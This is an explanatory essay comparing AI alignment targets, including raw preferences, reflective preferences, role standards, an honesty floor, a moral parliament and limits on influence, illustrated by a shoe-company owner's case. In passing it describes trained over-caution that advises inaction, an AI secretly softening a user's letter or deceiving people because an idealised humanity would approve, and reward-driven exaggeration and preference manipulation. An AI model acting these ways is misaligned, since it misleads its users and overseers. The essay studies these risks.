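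A system that only copied people's judgements should have their biases at about the same strength. Training a system to get the highest score can strengthen those biases, as the flattery example showed.

An assistant's tendency to advise inaction might also come from something other than the raters. Companies train assistants to be cautious, and advising someone to do nothing may look safer. In that case, correcting the raters' judgements would not help, and developers would have to change what they reward as safe.

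A stronger omission bias isn't necessarily a larger error. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will regard part of the human preference for omission as correct. But she should still worry if a model is more reluctant to act than she thinks is right, because its reluctance did not come from considering her reasons.

### Values or surface features

A model can also learn the wrong thing from someone who makes no mistakes. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learns from her choices might conclude that she wants a good explanation, or that she wants a family doctor. If it draws the second conclusion, it may steer her away from a specialist who would explain things better.

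*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model learns a person's values or the surface features that accompany them. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always favours one value over another, such as avoiding harm over correcting past errors. The option she picks also always has the same surface feature, such as formal language. The researchers then swap the features, so that the option with her preferred value has the informal language, and ask the model which she would choose. A model would score 1 if it always followed the value, 0 if it always followed the surface feature, and 0.5 if it guessed.

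Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Seeing 40 choices helped no more than seeing 5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Scores ranged from below average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition.

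Human bias can't explain these scores directly, because the imaginary user is perfectly consistent. Her choices fit two explanations equally well, just as the 62 per cent figure fitted four kinds of user, and the models tend to pick the one based on the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't know why. When the researchers named a value, the models could identify which option matched it, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

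Following the surface feature is sometimes reasonable, since some people choose a product for its tone. Values and surface features also seldom coincide as perfectly in real life as they do in this test. The models only read the choices in a prompt, so the scores don't show what a reward model would learn from thousands of choices. The nine models are also older than those now in use.

Real training data, such as the PRISM ratings, in which length is linked to apparent factuality, can contain both problems at once. Developers can reduce this confusion by collecting comparisons in which style and substance vary separately, such as a warm, honest answer against a cool, flattering one. The user's choices would then show whether she was responding to the warmth or the flattery. If it was the flattery, the developers would still have to decide whether to treat her liking for it as a bias.

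## What AI could be aligned with instead of raw preferences

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's behaviour should conform to. The simplest target is what people actually prefer, and most other proposals try to correct some of the errors in those preferences. But any correction depends on somebody's view of what counts as an error, and that person can be wrong too. A comparison of targets should therefore cover which human errors each one removes and whose judgement it still relies on.

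Suppose Nadia owns a company that sells cheap shoes. She tells customers that her suppliers treat their workers well, and she believes it. Two years ago an auditor sent her a report on her main supplier, but she has never opened it. The auditor had found people gluing soles in a room without ventilation, and eleven of them had nerve damage from the fumes. Nadia now asks an AI assistant, which can read all her files, to write a letter demanding that the supplier cut its prices by 10 per cent. This would leave the supplier with less money for ventilation. The assistant has to decide whether to mention the report.

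### Letting people have what they ask for

An assistant that serves Nadia's actual preferences writes the letter and doesn't mention the report. She asked only for a letter, and she has ignored the report for two years, which suggests that she would rather not hear about it.

There is a good case for serving people this way even when they may be mistaken. Nadia runs the company, and most adults resent paternalism (overriding or manipulating someone's choices for her own good). She can check whether the assistant wrote what she asked for and complain if it didn't, but she couldn't check whether it served what she would want on reflection, because nobody can ask the version of her who has reflected. It is also clear who is responsible if the letter does harm.

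People who correct others' values may also do so in their own interest. For example, a company that decides what its users really want may conclude that they want to spend more time on its app. Sticking to preferences doesn't remove this danger, because somebody still has to collect and combine them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that building a single powerful system to satisfy all of humanity's combined preferences would likely lead to a "tyranny of creator values" that threatens anyone with a different way of life. Kazeev and Phan add that in practice the combined preferences are those of whichever annotators the budget covered.

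The strength of these arguments depends on who bears the consequences. Dale and Saad suggest there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences if she is the only person it can significantly affect. They don't think one person's whims should direct a system that could shape the future of humanity. Nadia's assistant falls between these two cases. The paternalism objection has little force in her case, since telling her about the report would mainly protect the workers. An assistant that stays silent relies entirely on her judgement and corrects none of her errors.

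### An assistant that reasons like its user

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) defend the user's own judgement more carefully in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*. They argue that for important decisions, many people want an AI system that reasons as they would themselves with enough time and information, and that explains its reasoning truthfully. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author, argued in 2008 that framing effects make many moral intuitions unreliable. The two positions are compatible because the system would copy, for example, how a doctor allocates kidneys when she is calm and rested rather than at the end of a night shift.

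Researchers asked 150 people in the United States to compare three equally accurate imaginary AI systems. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained them with unfamiliar reasoning, and one used and explained human-like reasoning. A clear majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of respondents thought it essential that the system decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter thought this very desirable.

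This is modest support for the proposal. The researchers described the human-like system as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", who may reason quite differently from the participants. They also told participants to assume all the systems were equally accurate. If a user's reasoning is biased, a system that copies it will be less accurate than one that doesn't, and the survey doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up.

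Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues also have a plan for users whose reasons and choices conflict. In their example, a hiring manager says he values a variety of educational backgrounds, but his choices strongly favour elite universities. The system would show him the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision. This could remove slips, effects of tiredness and biases that a person disowns once he sees them, but not a prejudice that he still defends after reflection.

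"Enough information" surely includes the report, so Nadia's assistant should mention it. If she then decided after careful thought that the workers' health was the supplier's problem, the assistant would reason the same way. It would rely on her judgement for everything except what counts as enough information.

### What people would want on reflection

Idealised preferences are what a person would want if she were better informed and had thought the matter through. In an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described on the online forum LessWrong, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but he picks the wrong box. Anyone who imagines what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was will conclude that he really wants the other box.

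The most ambitious form of this idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises it, an AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, find the desires on which people converge, and base its goals on them. Where people still disagreed, the method would presumably give it no goal.

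Idealisation deals well with mistakes like Fred's, and it should also correct many errors caused by bad forecasts or the wording of a question. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes in what people want don't come from learning or reasoning. A person may practise an art until she appreciates it, or get used to oppressive conditions and stop wanting anything better. Her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so we can't decide which set an AI system should serve by asking which is better informed.

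It is less clear that reflection removes self-deception. More facts help when a false belief survives only because someone avoids the evidence, as Nadia does. But people can use extra time and intelligence to defend a belief as well as to test it. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were harder to convince that it was dangerous to them, and philosophers told to reflect were no less open to framing effects. If Nadia thought faster, she might just produce better excuses, such as that the factory pays more than farm work or that a rival would buy the shoes if she didn't.

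Some of those excuses might be good arguments. One test is whether she would accept them from a competitor. If she wouldn't, reflection has only made her self-deception more convincing. Yudkowsky's condition that people become more like those they wish to be would help if Nadia wishes to be fair rather than just to feel fair. To exclude rationalisation, designers would have to define good reflection more strictly, perhaps as weighing the evidence as she would if she had nothing to lose. More people might accept that standard because it concerns good reasoning rather than right and wrong, but it would still be the designers' judgement.

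Nobody could check the prediction either, because no fully informed Nadia exists to correct it. If the assistant predicts that she would drop her demand after reading the report, it could tell her what the auditor found and let her decide, or it could act on the prediction by writing a milder letter and saying nothing. Kazeev and Phan similarly worry that, under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI system might deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve.

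### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, whatever any one person prefers. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate AI answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy reading it. On this view, AI should be aligned with standards, and preferences are evidence about those standards and people's values.

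A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better. It recognises that the user's deeper values can matter more than her immediate request, and it doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and refuse if she asks it to harm that person directly.

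The people affected by a system should negotiate standards for it that none of them could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so a majority vote would allow it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, developers could ask the people most exposed to a kind of harm to rate how serious it is, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

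This corrects people's tendency to overlook costs that fall on someone else, which the other approaches mostly leave alone. But it doesn't correct errors that all the negotiators share, and the people who most need protection may not be included in the negotiations. Few companies would invite factory workers abroad to help set standards for office software. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that the results of participation may depend on how well a society can organise it, which could make existing inequalities worse.

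If people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ones those people would agree to in principle. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could have its own standards. The first suggestion has the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because someone has to predict what the shoe workers would accept.

Developers already use written principles as a version of this target. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for instance, sets out how Claude should act and why. In a method called constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then learns from the revisions. Outsiders can read published principles and object to them, which is much harder with the private reactions of thousands of raters. But Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues caution that even when a model cites a principle, nobody can yet reliably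 verify that the principle caused its decision. Constitutional AI also relies on the judgement of whoever wrote the principles, and on the model's own judgement when principles conflict.

A good human assistant who came across the auditor's report would tell Nadia, and an agreed standard is very unlikely to require silence. It is less clear whether the assistant should also refuse to write the letter. Asking for a discount is ordinary business, so the negotiators would have to decide whether it counts as harming the workers.

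### A floor that preferences cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they call these four requirements a floor. Systems can adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences over values, such as how far someone should rely on family in old age, but they should not go below the floor even where most people would like them to. In one survey, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. An assistant that helped everyone get jobs that way would contribute to keeping the practice going.

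The proposal depends on checking each requirement against something other than approval. Developers can measure competence by whether a business plan produces a business, accuracy by how closely forecasts match outcomes, and honesty by whether a model's statements match its internal estimates. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, and they don't assume that every law is just.

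They make honesty a limit rather than one goal among several because a system rewarded only for results would learn to exaggerate. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment follow it more closely, and runners who overrate their chances keep training, so exaggeration would raise the system's score if developers graded it on health or fitness.

A penalty for lying would not reliably prevent this. Suppose an honest answer earns the system 60 points for its results and a helpful lie earns 70. With a penalty of 5 points, the lie still scores higher, 65 to 60. Developers could raise the penalty to 15, but a lie that earned 80 points before the penalty would still score higher than the honest answer. If honesty is a limit instead of a penalty, the system chooses the best of the honest answers, however useful a lie would be. Kazeev and Phan compare this to an honest doctor, who can choose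 what to emphasise and when to say it but doesn't make things up.

In Nadia's case, the quickest way to get ventilation into the factory might be to tell her falsely that a journalist has a copy of the report. The floor rules this out. It also rules out keeping quiet about the report to please her, because Kazeev and Phan count strategic omission to win approval as dishonest.

Critics may object that the floor reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that people choose external checks from within a tradition, but reply that the checks don't depend on what a population prefers. The reply works fairly well for accuracy, since a forecast turns out right or wrong whoever made it.

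A bigger problem is that the floor leaves out much of morality. One of Kazeev and Phan's examples of a widespread harmful practice is the physical punishment of children. Roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think it necessary for raising a child properly, and it is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant could describe the harm accurately, break no law and still help a parent who thinks the discipline is worth the harm. To rule that out, someone has to judge that the child's suffering matters more, and none of the four checks can establish this. Kazeev and Phan do allow for separate limits on requests that are legal but harmful, but setting those limits would require answering the same moral question.

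The same gap affects the shoe workers. Once Nadia knows about the report, the assistant can write her letter if the factory is legal, because the floor measures competence by the user's goal, and her goal is a lower price.

### A parliament of moral views

Evidence about the origins of moral beliefs could affect any of these targets. Dale and Saad point out that people may want AI systems to take such evidence into account, and a system that serves their preferences would then have to do so. The evidence might be a reason to exclude preferences that come from hostility to outsiders if the target is the result of a vote, or it might lower confidence in a moral principle if that is the target.

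But a system that is too easily persuaded by debunking arguments would be dangerous. If it learned to reject prejudice as a product of tribal feeling, it might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad would rather have systems change their values too little than too much, because people can make a missed improvement later but may not survive a disastrous change.

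They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks. In a simple version, developers take three copies of a language model and train one to reason as a utilitarian, one to put duties first and one to follow common-sense morality. They can act only if a large majority or all of them agree. As a test, the researchers suggest showing the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The members then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, any one member can block the killing.

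The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each of the three has a 10 per cent chance of approving a terrible action and their errors are independent, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, they will approve it one time in ten, as often as a single system would. Copies of one model with different instructions may well share most of their errors. Requiring unanimity also blocks some good actions. If each member independently approves a good action 80 per cent of the time, the parliament approves it only about 51 per cent of the time.

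Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach suits situations where waiting is safe, unlike driving on a motorway. They designed it for powerful systems, not office letters, but Nadia's case shows how waiting can do harm. All three members would probably vote to tell her about the report. If they then disagreed about the letter, the parliament would not write it, and the workers would keep breathing the fumes. The parliament reduces the risk from any one moral theory, but it relies on whoever chooses the outlooks and decides how much agreement to require.

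### Limits on how AI changes people

All these targets are harder to apply if AI systems change what people want. A system rewarded for satisfying users can do well by making them easier to satisfy, for instance by getting them used to short, exciting videos. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes letting a system pursue a user's well-being only within five limits on how it affects her.

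- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values.
- When she looks back at the end of a set period, she should approve of what happened.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To limit how much the system changes a person's preferences, developers estimate the distance between the preferences they expect her to have with the system and those they expect under a baseline, such as very little intervention. This distance must stay below one limit at every point in time, and its total over the whole period must stay below another. Without such a rule, a manipulative system could pass the test of whether she approves in retrospect, because someone it had turned into a devoted fan would approve of the change.

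These limits address cases, which the other proposals can miss, where a system worsens the person's judgement it is supposed to serve. But someone has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits express value choices. They also accept that comparing people with how they would otherwise have developed is not enough when their existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

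Nadia's belief that the workers are well treated is a factual error, so the assistant may correct it, but the rule only requires it not to make the error worse. Kanwal and Tran apply the rule to facts and not to moral disagreements, so it doesn't permit the assistant to correct how much she cares about the workers. The limit on how fast her preferences can change could even count against telling her. If reading the report changed her view of her business overnight, her preferences would move far from the baseline, even though the cause was true information she already owned. The workers also matter only indirectly, because the system's goal is Nadia's well-being.

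### If Nadia doesn't want to know

Most of these targets allow or require the assistant to mention the report. They differ more if Nadia replies, "I don't want to know, just write the letter." The table gives the most likely response under each target.

| Target | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|
| Her actual preferences | Writes the letter |
| Her own reasoning | Points out the conflict with what she tells customers, then follows her decision |
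| What she would want on reflection | Acts on its prediction of what an informed Nadia would want, which may mean a milder letter |
| Standards for its role | Writes or refuses, depending on whether the agreed standards count the letter as harming others |
| The floor | Writes the letter if the factory is legal, but won't state in it that the workers are well treated |
| The parliament | Writes the letter only if its members largely agree |
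| Limits on influence | Probably writes the letter and doesn't keep pressing her |

The differences come from disagreements about values, such as whether Nadia has a right not to know and how much the workers' health counts against her freedom to run her business. People plausibly have a right not to know their own genetic risk of an incurable disease, but such a right is harder to defend when someone else bears the harm. A developer who chooses a target because it gives the right answer here has already answered these questions, and Nadia or the workers might reasonably answer them differently.

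Some corrections need much less agreement than others. If the assistant tells Nadia once what is in her own files, it only has to assume that a true and relevant fact is worth mentioning. She can check it and still do as she likes. If the assistant secretly softens her letter, it has to be right about what she would want, and she may never find out if it is wrong. Openly refusing to write the letter also puts the assistant's judgement, or its developers', in place of hers, but she can see the refusal, argue with it, and write the letter herself.
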